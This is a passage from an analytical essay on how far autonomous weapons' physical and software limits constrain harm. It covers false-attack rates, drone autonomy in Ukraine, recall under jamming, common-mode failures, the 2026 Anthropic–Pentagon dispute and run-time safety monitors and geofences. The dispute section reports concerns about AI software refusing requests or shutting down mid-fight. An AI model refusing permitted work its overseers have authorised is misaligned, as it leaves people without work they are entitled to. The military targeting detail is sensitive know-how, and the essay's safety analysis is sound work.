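The picture changes once there are real targets. Let there be μ of them per square kilometre, and let q be the probability that the sensor recognises one when it passes over it. In each small patch, the chances of a false attack and of a correct one are in the ratio λp to μq. That ratio is the same in every patch, so it doesn't matter how many patches the weapon searches before it attacks something. The share of attacks that are false is

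λp / (λp + μq)

and A does not appear. With one real target for every two square kilometres (μ = 0.5) and q = 0.8, the share is 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent, for any area. Jacques derives the chance of a correct attack in this case, and Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, add the chance of a false one. Dividing one by the other gives the same result.

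Shrinking the search area therefore makes attacks rarer but no more accurate. Suppose a commander keeps launching munitions until 40 real targets have been attacked. This takes about 50 munitions with the large search area and about 84 with the small one, where many find nothing. In both cases, ten munitions attack the wrong thing. Limiting each weapon's search protects civilians only if the commander doesn't launch more weapons to compensate.

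Better recognition lowers the share of attacks that are false, and so does a higher threshold for calling something a target. Kish and colleagues model the trade-off in an example with ten non-targets for every real target. At the threshold that produces the most correct attacks, the munition recognises only about half of the real targets it passes over, which is tolerable because it will encounter others. It then has a 79 per cent chance of attacking a real target and a 16 per cent chance of a false attack. If a planner limits the chance of a false attack to 10 per cent, the munition has to pass up about seven in ten real targets, but its chance of a correct attack falls only to 71 per cent.

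### Where the assumptions fail

The area cancels only because, in the model, real targets are spread as evenly as non-targets. If the search area contains a single target, enlarging it adds non-targets but no targets. Jacques also works out this case, and the table applies the formulas to the same figures as before.

| Situation | Result | 1.8 km² searched | 1,080 km² searched |
|---|---|---|---|
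| No real targets | Chance of a false attack | 16% | almost 100% |
| Targets spread evenly | Chance of a false attack | 12% | 20% |
| Targets spread evenly | Share of attacks that are false | 20% | 20% |
| One target in the area | Chance of a false attack | 10% | 99% |
| One target in the area | Share of attacks that are false | 12% | 99% |

A small search area is therefore very valuable to a commander who already knows roughly where the target is. Kish and colleagues model a target whose position follows a bell curve around a known point, with the munition spiralling outwards from that point. If the munition can search out to ten standard deviations, its best chance of a correct attack is about 62 per cent, with a 38 per cent chance of a false one. Putting a limit of two standard deviations into their formulas, with the same threshold, gives 57 per cent and 25 per cent. The chance of a correct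 attack falls only slightly because the target is unlikely to be outside the smaller area.

The model also assumes that errors are independent, and Jacques shows why they may not be. In his example, munitions mistake the average non-target for a target 10 per cent of the time, but some types of object are much more confusing than others. If one munition has mistaken an object for a target, the object is probably of a confusing type, and the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5 per cent. Requiring two munitions to agree before an attack would therefore let through 1.45 per cent of non-targets, rather than the 1 per cent expected if errors were independent.

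Finally, λ depends on where the weapon is. Jacques contrasts a search for a missile launcher in the desert, where little else resembles one, with a search for a command van around a highway intersection. A commander who chooses an area with a hundredth as many civilian vehicles cuts λ from 5 to 0.05. With evenly spread targets, the share of false attacks drops from 20 per cent to about 0.25 per cent, a reduction that shrinking the area could not achieve.

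Physical limits help with this choice indirectly. A reconnaissance drone can survey 1.8 square kilometres just before the launch, but not 1,080. A long search is risky even with the lower λ, because the munition would have about a 66 per cent chance of a false attack if the large area contained no real targets. The commander's estimate of λ may also be wrong. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) takes the density of false targets from battlefield intelligence, which could go out of date within hours if refugees start using a road.

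Sari observes that automated systems have so far mostly attacked targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A good record under those conditions is partly due to low λ, so it gives little reason to expect a similar record from a weapon that searches a town.

### The dilemma of narrow sensing

A radar-homing weapon cannot search for people, because people do not emit radar pulses. Its sensor readings are the same whether or not there is a crowd below, so even the worst policy could not use them to find one. If the weapon can navigate, it could still fly to the coordinates of a stadium, but its inability to search for people is a real gain in the worst-case test.

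For the same reason, the weapon cannot detect a crowd standing beside the radar it is diving on. The false-attack model leaves out harm to the crowd because the radar may be a lawful target, but the legal rule against excessive harm to civilians covers that harm.

The obvious remedy is to add a camera. The weapon could then detect a bus parked next to the radar and call off the attack, and it could also catch some mistakes about the target itself. If the combined sensors reduced p from 0.02 to 0.002 and left q unchanged, the share of false attacks in the earlier example would fall from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

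A camera that helps a weapon avoid a bus can also help it hit one. In the worst-case test, richer sensing adds to Π(E), the set of policies the weapon can carry out, so it can raise H*(E) but never lower it. The same camera can therefore reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes while increasing the harm a bad objective could do.

A more detailed sensor is not always more accurate. Sari notes that the Harpy confirms its target by detecting a hostile radar signal, the feature that defines the target category. A camera can only show what a target looks like, and a lorry can look like a rocket launcher. The narrower sensor may well be better, though only for identifying a working air defence radar.

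Whether a weapon should have a camera depends on which failure is more likely. If the weapon has a fixed, well-tested homing rule, an ordinary mistake seems far more likely than an objective of seeking out buses, so a camera is probably worth having. The case for a camera is weaker if the weapon has a learned policy that nobody fully understands, or if an enemy might alter its software. Either way, the camera helps only if the software uses it properly, and under the strong claim, physical limits were supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the software.

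As a compromise, a designer could let the camera cancel an attack but never start one. Separate hardware would keep the warhead from firing unless the radar receiver had a signal, and the camera's output would go only to a circuit that aborts the dive. The weapon could still home only on radars. At worst, the camera would cancel the wrong attacks, sparing isolated radars and allowing attacks on radars with people nearby. That would still be bad, but the harm would be much more limited than from a weapon that can search for people anywhere.

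### Camera-guided drones in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine have moved towards camera guidance largely because of jamming. A pilot steers by a video link, and if the link fails just before impact, the drone usually misses. With image-based terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software follows it for the rest of the flight without the link.

The best public figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews. It reports that around 10 to 20 per cent of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent succeed with it. The range at which the software recognises targets grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

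These success rates measure how often a drone reaches its target, and they don't include an estimate of p. A drone could reach 80 per cent of the things it aims at and still aim at the wrong things. CSIS reports that decoys, bad weather and dense towns confuse the recognition software, but doesn't say how often. Neither army seems to have published the rate at which these systems mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and without it outsiders can't work out the share of false attacks.

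Most of the drones in the CSIS study were not autonomous weapons, because a person still chose the target. Neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By May 2026, one Ukrainian corps had so many Hornet drones autonomously hunting Russian supply trucks, up to 100 miles behind the front, that they occasionally crossed paths, according to Trench Art's *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026). Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

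The Hornet's camera acquires targets at an average range of 300 to 500 metres, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. Even with that short range, a strip 500 metres wide along a 100-mile flight covers about 80 square kilometres. The model's assumption of even density also fails when a drone follows supply roads, because civilian traffic uses the same roads.

As of October 2025, Ukraine did not let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because the drones spend too long over Russian cities and other civilian areas, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). It is unclear how that rule applies to the Hornet, or whether a person approves each of its attacks.

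Russia appears to have gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the V2U drone is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. CSIS adds that Russia has kept using and modifying the V2U despite civilian casualties. Those casualties do not establish that the classifier made mistakes, because the wreckage would look the same whether the classifier misidentified a civilian car as military or the drone's settings allowed it to attack any car.

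ZIR, a Ukrainian camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap, illustrates the dilemma over richer sensing. Drone makers can fit it to almost any strike drone. According to CSIS, its software can identify infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. A drone that can recognize civilian cars can better avoid them, but somebody could also set it to attack them without changing its battery, its camera or anything else that physically limits it.

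More training data should reduce some of these errors. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, June 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train targeting models. Much of that footage presumably shows soldiers and military vehicles near the front, where few school buses drive, so it may improve recognition of tanks (q) more than it reduces mistakes about school buses (p).

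## Connectivity and numbers: recall, retasking and shared failures

Fuel, steering and sensors limit a weapon throughout its flight. A radio link lets people change what the weapon does after launch. The simplest use is recall: an operator sends an abort command, and the weapon turns back or flies into empty ground. An operator can also send new coordinates or a new target profile. Technicians can send updated software to every weapon of a type at once, and weapons can exchange messages so that two don't dive on the same tank.

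An enemy may be able to use the same link. Anyone who can imitate the operator can call off an attack and, if the link carries target data, choose a different target. Encryption makes this hard, but it depends on secret keys that someone may lose and on software that may contain mistakes. Scharre recalls that two hackers revealed in 2015 that they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

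A weapon with no command receiver cannot act on a forged command, but an enemy can interfere with it in other ways. Scharre distinguishes hacking from spoofing (feeding a system false data) and from exploiting its predictable behaviour. For example, an enemy who knows that a munition attacks a certain type of radar can park such a radar beside a hospital. Even a weapon that has no contact with its operators may have a satellite navigation receiver, which is also a radio input, and malicious software can get aboard before launch. Isolation blocks the most direct way to take over a weapon in flight, but it also makes recall impossible.

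### When civilians arrive after launch

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition towards a valley 30 kilometres away, where a reconnaissance drone has just shown military trucks and nobody else. At 50 metres per second, the flight takes ten minutes. Two minutes after launch, three buses full of evacuees turn into the valley. The drone's pilot spots them a minute later and spends another minute contacting the crew, who take a minute to decide. The abort command goes out five minutes after launch, when the munition is still 15 kilometres away, so the buses are safe if the link works.

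If the munition has no link, it arrives on time. Its sensor and target profile then determine whether it attacks a bus. The fuel limit does not help, because the crew had to load enough fuel to reach the valley.

Recall works only if the news arrives in time. If civilians appear t minutes after launch, and people need r minutes to notice, decide and transmit, the flight has to last longer than t + r, which is five minutes here. A HARM flies for about four and a half, so its flight would already be over. But a short flight also leaves less time for the situation to change. If groups of civilians arrive at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a flight of T hours is

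1 − exp(−T/2)

That is about 4 per cent for the HARM and 71 per cent for a Harpy that flies for two and a half hours. Recall therefore matters most for long-endurance weapons, but Scharre warns that it may not be possible to recall Harpies already in the air. A self-destruct timer can partly replace recall, but it cannot react to the buses.

Designers also have to choose what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. It might attack unless it receives an abort command, or attack only while it keeps receiving permission. If an enemy jams the link, no one can call off the first kind of weapon, while the second kind can't attack. Requiring permission protects civilian buses, but it also lets an enemy protect tanks with a jammer.

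Recall counts for little in the worst-case test. If the abort command passes through the guidance software, a bad policy might not act on it. A designer can avoid this by wiring a separate receiver to the warhead's firing circuit. If that receiver can only abort, an enemy who forges its signal can cancel an attack but can't choose the target. Recall is still a soft limit because it fails when the signal doesn't get through.

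### Jamming and lost links in Ukraine

A small attack drone is most likely to lose contact with its pilot in the last few hundred metres, when it is flying low, close to the enemy's jammers and far from its own transmitter. Software that steers the drone over this final stretch saves a great deal of money. In a 2025 study of Ukraine, CSIS found that crews with autonomous navigation often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

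Reports from 2026 describe the same pressure. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine") (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the way. The same month, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones lock on to targets without a live connection, leaving a $1.5 million Russian jammer with "nothing left to break". In August, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment described drones that complete their missions after jamming has cut off the operator, in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

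Russia has a similar problem because Ukraine jams its satellite navigation. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Russia's long-range Geran drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. This makes them harder to jam or to divert with a false position signal.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes cheap Ukrainian radio links that do this by changing frequency and switching between several receivers. An enemy could in theory predict the frequency changes and send false commands, but Russian units appear far better at jamming signals than at faking them. On this evidence, lost contact is a much more common problem in Ukraine than hostile takeover. A link can also reveal information to the enemy. Euromaidan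 Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces intercepted, which shows the drone staying on its target after losing its signal.

Anyone who relies on recall to make a weapon safe should assume that the enemy will block the signal when it is most needed. If the weapon's software keeps running without the link, testers have to treat the weapon as isolated in the worst case, however good its radio is.

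### Harm through the network

A weapon's fuel limits how far it can carry its warhead, but not how far it can send messages. According to CSIS, Ukrainian authorities increasingly require drones and reconnaissance systems to send data in real time to a shared picture of the battlefield. The army also wants a single chain in which reconnaissance drones find and track targets for strike drones and artillery.

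The small drone from the range calculations can fly 18 kilometres. If its camera mistakes a row of farm lorries for rocket launchers and it posts their coordinates to the shared map, a friendly rocket battery 70 kilometres away could fire on them. The drone could then run out of power and land without having damaged anything itself. A drone with a bad objective, or one under an enemy's control, could do more harm by falsely reporting launchers in a town it has never seen and could not reach.

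The capability envelope of a connected weapon therefore has to include the attacks that others might make because of its reports. Its limits then depend on how the recipients check those reports, for example by requiring a second sensor to confirm each target or having a person compare the report with recent pictures. Such checks can fail when one report reaches a commander through several systems and looks like several reports. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

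A designer can prevent this kind of harm by letting the weapon receive messages but not send them. However, its operators then cannot see what it is doing and may not know they need to recall it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the reliability of decision-making software was central to a dispute between the US Department of Defense (also known as the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Department wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The disagreement over weapons was about possible future use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that the Department had put Claude, or any other frontier model, into an autonomous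 weapon.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody can count on such weapons to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He also wrote that the Department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said that a "basic unpredictability" in AI models remains unsolved, and warned of a large army of drones with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot.

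The Department denied that it wanted what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026). He also wrote in a post that the Department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). But "human involvement" can mean quite little. The Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can supply that judgement by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets.

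Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Department, gave examples in a podcast covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He considered an autonomous interception low-risk because it would happen in space, against a weapon already on its way. In another, a laser shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but he did not want to negotiate exceptions when he couldn't predict what the military would need over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

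Michael's own worry about reliability, he told Fortune (2026), was that the software might go down or refuse a request in the middle of a fight and leave troops at risk. Anthropic was mainly concerned about a weapon attacking when it should not. A physical limit can reduce the harm from such an attack but not from software failing to act when it should, though both are failures of goal alignment.

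Michael's examples fit the weaker claim about physical limits. There are no buses in space, and a laser fixed to a base can burn only what comes within its range. The exceptions he says Anthropic offered suggest the company also saw such cases as less dangerous. A contract for "any lawful use" has no such limits, so safety depends far more on the software or on the Department's own rules. Michael thought those rules were enough, telling Breaking Defense that the Department had had many regulations on autonomy for years.

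In March, the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September by two votes to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

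In the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic said that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A military that isolates its weapons by refusing updates keeps an ageing model with all its known faults. If it accepts updates, it has to trust the supplier, and one bad update can reach every weapon that uses the model.

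### How damage grows with time and numbers

Scharre assesses the risk of an autonomous weapon by how likely it is to stop behaving as its operators intend and how much damage it can do before they correct it. If a person approves each attack, the weapon has to stop and wait, so a fault normally causes one wrong strike at a time. If a person only supervises, the damage grows until that person notices the fault and steps in. A weapon that is out of contact carries on until it runs out of ammunition or finishes its mission.

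For a fleet, a rough formula is

total false attacks = n × min(k × t, m)

where n is the number of weapons, k is how many false attacks each makes per hour once the fault appears, t is the time in hours before someone stops them, and m is the number of missiles each carries. Take 100 drones with six missiles each and a fault that makes every drone attack a wrong target every ten minutes. If the operators stop them after half an hour, there are 300 false attacks. If jamming keeps the operators from stopping them, there are 600.

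Half an hour may be optimistic. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators reacted within seconds but misunderstood what was wrong because indicators had failed or were out of sight. They took eight minutes to find a valve wrongly left closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to find another stuck open. The drone crew might similarly see explosions and assume the weapons are working.

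Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that small autonomous weapons are dangerous because they scale. Ten thousand autonomous drones need only enough people to launch them, rather than the thousands of pilots that piloted drones would need, so a small group with enough money could kill as many people as an army. He therefore regards them as potential weapons of mass destruction, even if each carries only enough explosive to kill one person.

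Scale is a serious problem for the strong claim about physical limits. Suppose each drone can kill at most one person and the maximum acceptable harm, h, is five deaths. Each drone passes the worst-case test by itself, but ten thousand could kill ten thousand people. The test therefore has to cover all the weapons launched together, which is one reason some treaty proposals would limit the number of attacks. Tight limits on each weapon may even make the problem worse, because a drone with a smaller battery and explosive charge is cheaper and easier to transport.

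Russell's argument is mostly about people who intend mass killing. Any short-range drones they used would have to start close to the victims, and wind, walls, nets and guns would stop many of them. But a state at war can already build drones in large numbers. Ukraine built nearly two million in 2024, according to CSIS, and began buying 10,000 with AI features that year. It is less clear that a small group could acquire and launch so many without anyone noticing.

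### Ten thousand weapons and one flaw

Suppose an army launches 10,000 single-use weapons, each with a 1 per cent chance of making a false attack. If the errors are independent, the expected number of false attacks is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

so the total will almost always lie between 70 and 130. A hundred false attacks would be terrible, but a commander could at least know roughly what to expect and decide whether to accept it.

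Now suppose that all the weapons run the same software, with a 1 per cent chance that conditions on the day trigger a flaw in it. The average number of false attacks is still 100 (0.01 × 10,000). But in 99 launches out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and in the other one all 10,000 weapons make false attacks. This is a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many weapons fail in the same way at the same time.

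The table adds a third case, in which half the weapons run one program and half run another, and each program has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing.

| Source of error | Average false attacks | Chance of none | Chance of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| One shared program | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Two separate programs | 100 | 98% | 0.01% |

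Using two programs makes the worst outcome a hundred times less likely, but it creates an almost 2 per cent chance of 5,000 false attacks. In practice the gain would be smaller, because separate teams often make similar mistakes, and two classifiers may learn from the same pictures.

Real errors usually fall between independent and fully shared. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two weapons, the variance of the total (the square of the standard deviation) is

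n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

In a large enough fleet, even a slight tendency for weapons to fail together accounts for most of the risk. With n = 10,000 weapons, a failure probability of p = 0.01 and a correlation of only 0.01 between failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 100, compared with 10 if failures were independent.

Scharre gives an example of a shared flaw. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software. Scharre also cites error rates of 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing. Even at the lower rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain at least 2,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but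 every F-35 running the same version of the software would have the same errors.

Learned classifiers have the same weakness, because a manufacturer trains a network once and copies it. Scharre describes research in which networks that were generally good at recognising objects identified images resembling static as animals or other things, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Recognition has improved much since then, but two copies of a network still make the same mistake when they receive the same image. The flaw can also spread between types of weapon. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms sell recognition software in small modules that fit anything from small attack drones to gun turrets on ground vehicles. A physical limit on one of these machines does not stop a flaw in the module from affecting the others.

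Testing more weapons measures independent errors well. If an army flies 1,000 weapons and about ten make false attacks, it can estimate p fairly well. Testing reveals much less about a shared flaw, because 1,000 flights in the same weather over the same ground amount to a single trial. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of conditions trigger a flaw, the army would need to test the weapons in about 300 different sets of conditions without a failure. Those conditions would also have to be typical of the war to come, which nobody can guarantee.

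An army can reduce the danger by launching in stages. If it sends 100 weapons, checks what they hit and only then sends the next 100, a shared flaw causes about 100 false attacks instead of 10,000. This works only if someone can see the results quickly and the army can wait. An attack meant to overwhelm air defences needs all its weapons to arrive together.

Scharre argues that differences between people naturally protect against mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is largely true of judgements made on the spot, but less true of mistakes caused by bad intelligence or a bad order, which can send many careful people to the same wrong address.

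### How one wrong strike can escalate a conflict

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American intelligence officers had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, China suspended military contacts with the United States, and many people in China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. People chose that target, but an autonomous weapon could make a similar error.

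The physical harm in Belgrade was small by the standards of the war, but the political harm depended on what the Chinese government and public believed about American intentions. Limiting a bomb's fuel or explosive doesn't control those beliefs, so a worst-case test that counts only deaths and damage will underestimate the harm a weapon can do in a crisis.

Scharre is most concerned about armed drones on patrol. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, since it cannot come back. A reusable drone can patrol a tense border before any war has begun, and if it selects its own targets, its software may in effect determine whether one starts. It could attack a genuine enemy radar that matches its target profile when its government wanted no attack. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* adds that small or stealthy weapons could make surprise attacks easier. A government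 that believed its nuclear forces were at risk might then react to a single strike as if it were the first of many.

An unintended strike does not always lead to escalation. The drone that crashed in Zagreb in 2022 had carried a bomb through the airspace of three NATO countries, and none of them retaliated. Governments can investigate, apologise and choose to believe each other, and "the software failed" might be an easier excuse to accept than "our officers misread the map". But this process takes time and becomes harder if more strikes follow. If two governments agree a ceasefire while isolated munitions that they cannot recall are still in the air, the next explosion may look like a deliberate breach.

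## Geofences, timers and safety monitors enforced by software

A weapon's physical limits usually allow it to operate over a far larger area than its mission requires. Suppose a drone has to hunt vehicles in a district ten kilometres square, 600 kilometres from its launcher. The fuel that gets it there would take it just as far in any other direction, so it can reach about 1.1 million square kilometres, some 11,000 times the area of the district. The crew can't shrink that area by loading less fuel, because the drone would then be unable to reach the district.

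A geofence can shrink that area. A corridor 20 kilometres wide from the launcher to the district covers about 12,000 square kilometres, roughly 1 per cent of the reachable area, and the crew can draw a new one for every launch. A timer can limit when the drone attacks. At 50 metres per second, the flight to the district takes 200 minutes. If the software allows attacks only in the ten minutes after that, the drone can attack along just 30 kilometres of its path. But the drone also needs a position check, because a headwind of 5 metres per second would leave it 60 kilometres short of the district when those ten minutes began.

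Geofences and timers are soft limits, but a designer can make them much more dependable by separating the software that enforces them from the software that flies the weapon.

### How a monitor overrules the main controller

Engineers call this separation run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a main controller that pursues the mission and a much simpler monitor that can overrule it. The main controller may be a human pilot or a neural network that nobody can verify. Such networks already fly fighters in tests: Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 intercepts against a live target. The monitor has a backup manoeuvre ready, which for a winged drone might be a hard turn into a holding circle. In one common design, it repeats these steps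 several times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre.
4. If the simulated path stays inside the boundary and ends in the holding circle, the command goes through.
5. If it doesn't, the backup manoeuvre takes over.

The monitor has to keep the vehicle in a smaller safe set, the positions and speeds from which the backup manoeuvre still works. Checking that the vehicle is inside the boundary now isn't enough, because it may already be moving too fast to stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

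If the vehicle starts in the safe set, it stays there. The monitor allows only commands that lead to another point from which the backup works, and when it rejects a command, the vehicle is still at a point that passed the last check. This is true whatever the main controller's goals are. Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller", which is close to the strong claim about physical limits, except that a monitor enforces the limits instead of physics. But they also warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

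A working monitor shrinks the set of policies a weapon can carry out, and so may lower the worst harm it can do. Anyone running the worst-case test can count that reduction only if they trust the monitor. The monitor can enforce only limits based on what it can calculate, such as position, height and time, so it can keep a drone inside a district but can't tell whether the vehicle below is a bus.

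### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually simulates one manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five g, and compares the simulated path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffer, the system takes control until the aircraft is clear.

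In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

By May 2020 the system had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin count that Defence Blog quotes. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives a later count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of the fatal accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

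This is good evidence that a simple monitor can rescue a vehicle whose main controller has failed completely, but it applies only partly to weapons. The ground stays where the map shows it and a pilot wants to avoid hitting it, whereas a weapon's boundary may not be marked in the landscape and an enemy may want the weapon to cross it.

Auto GCAS also shows how much a monitor depends on its users tolerating it. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Pilots can also switch it off, and one said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. Commanders might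 treat geofences the same way. If a cautious fence keeps turning drones back from real targets, somebody will probably redraw it with less margin.

### Working out where to turn

A drone has to start turning before it reaches a geofence because it can't stop there. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared has a turn radius, v²/a, of 45 metres, so it needs that distance to turn parallel to a boundary straight ahead. If the monitor and the control surfaces take half a second to respond, the drone flies another 15 metres first. If its navigation may be wrong by 50 metres, the boundary may be that much closer than it appears. The drone must therefore begin turning 110 metres before the boundary.

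The table repeats the calculation for a missile at 250 metres per second with the same sideways acceleration.

| | Drone, 30 m/s | Missile, 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Room to turn | 45 m | 3,125 m |
| Half a second of delay | 15 m | 125 m |
| Navigation error | 50 m | 50 m |
| Total margin | 110 m | 3,300 m |

Navigation error is the largest part of the drone's margin, while turning accounts for nearly all of the missile's because the room needed to turn grows with the square of speed. A wind of 10 metres per second towards the boundary would add about 30 metres to the drone's margin. The fence also has to be set back from whatever it protects by the distance that the warhead's fragments can fly.

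Margins like these make small fences impractical. If the drone turns back whenever it comes within 110 metres of the edge, it can use about 0.6 square kilometres of a fenced area one kilometre square, and none of an area 220 metres across.

A monitor that waits until the last moment and then orders the hardest possible turn is safe but abrupt. A smoother method uses a barrier condition. Let h be the drone's spare distance, meaning its distance from the boundary minus the margin it needs on its present heading. The safe set is everywhere that h ≥ 0, and the condition is

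dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the drone may use up its spare distance, but only at a rate in proportion to how much it has left. When it has none left, it may not lose any more.

Suppose α is 0.5 per second. A drone flying straight at the fence uses up 30 metres of spare distance each second, which the condition allows only while h is at least 60 metres. That point is 170 metres from the fence. From there the drone has to begin curving away. With 20 metres to spare, it may lose no more than 10 metres per second. If the drone obeys throughout,

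h(t) ≥ h(0) × exp(−αt)

and since the right-hand side never reaches zero, neither does h. A larger α lets the drone fly closer before the monitor steps in, at the price of a sharper turn. At each moment the monitor picks, from the commands that satisfy the condition, the one nearest to what the main controller asked for.

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), named after the method it describes, gives the main theorem that a system can stay in its safe set if a suitable function h exists. The hard part is finding h. Distance from the fence isn't enough, because a drone ten metres away and flying straight at it has no command that satisfies the condition. h must also account for the room the drone needs to turn, so that it always has a command that satisfies the condition.

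Even a perfect geofence doesn't determine what a drone does after it reaches the boundary. If the drone turns back and circles, it will eventually run out of fuel and come down somewhere inside the fence, possibly with a live warhead.

### What breaks the guarantee

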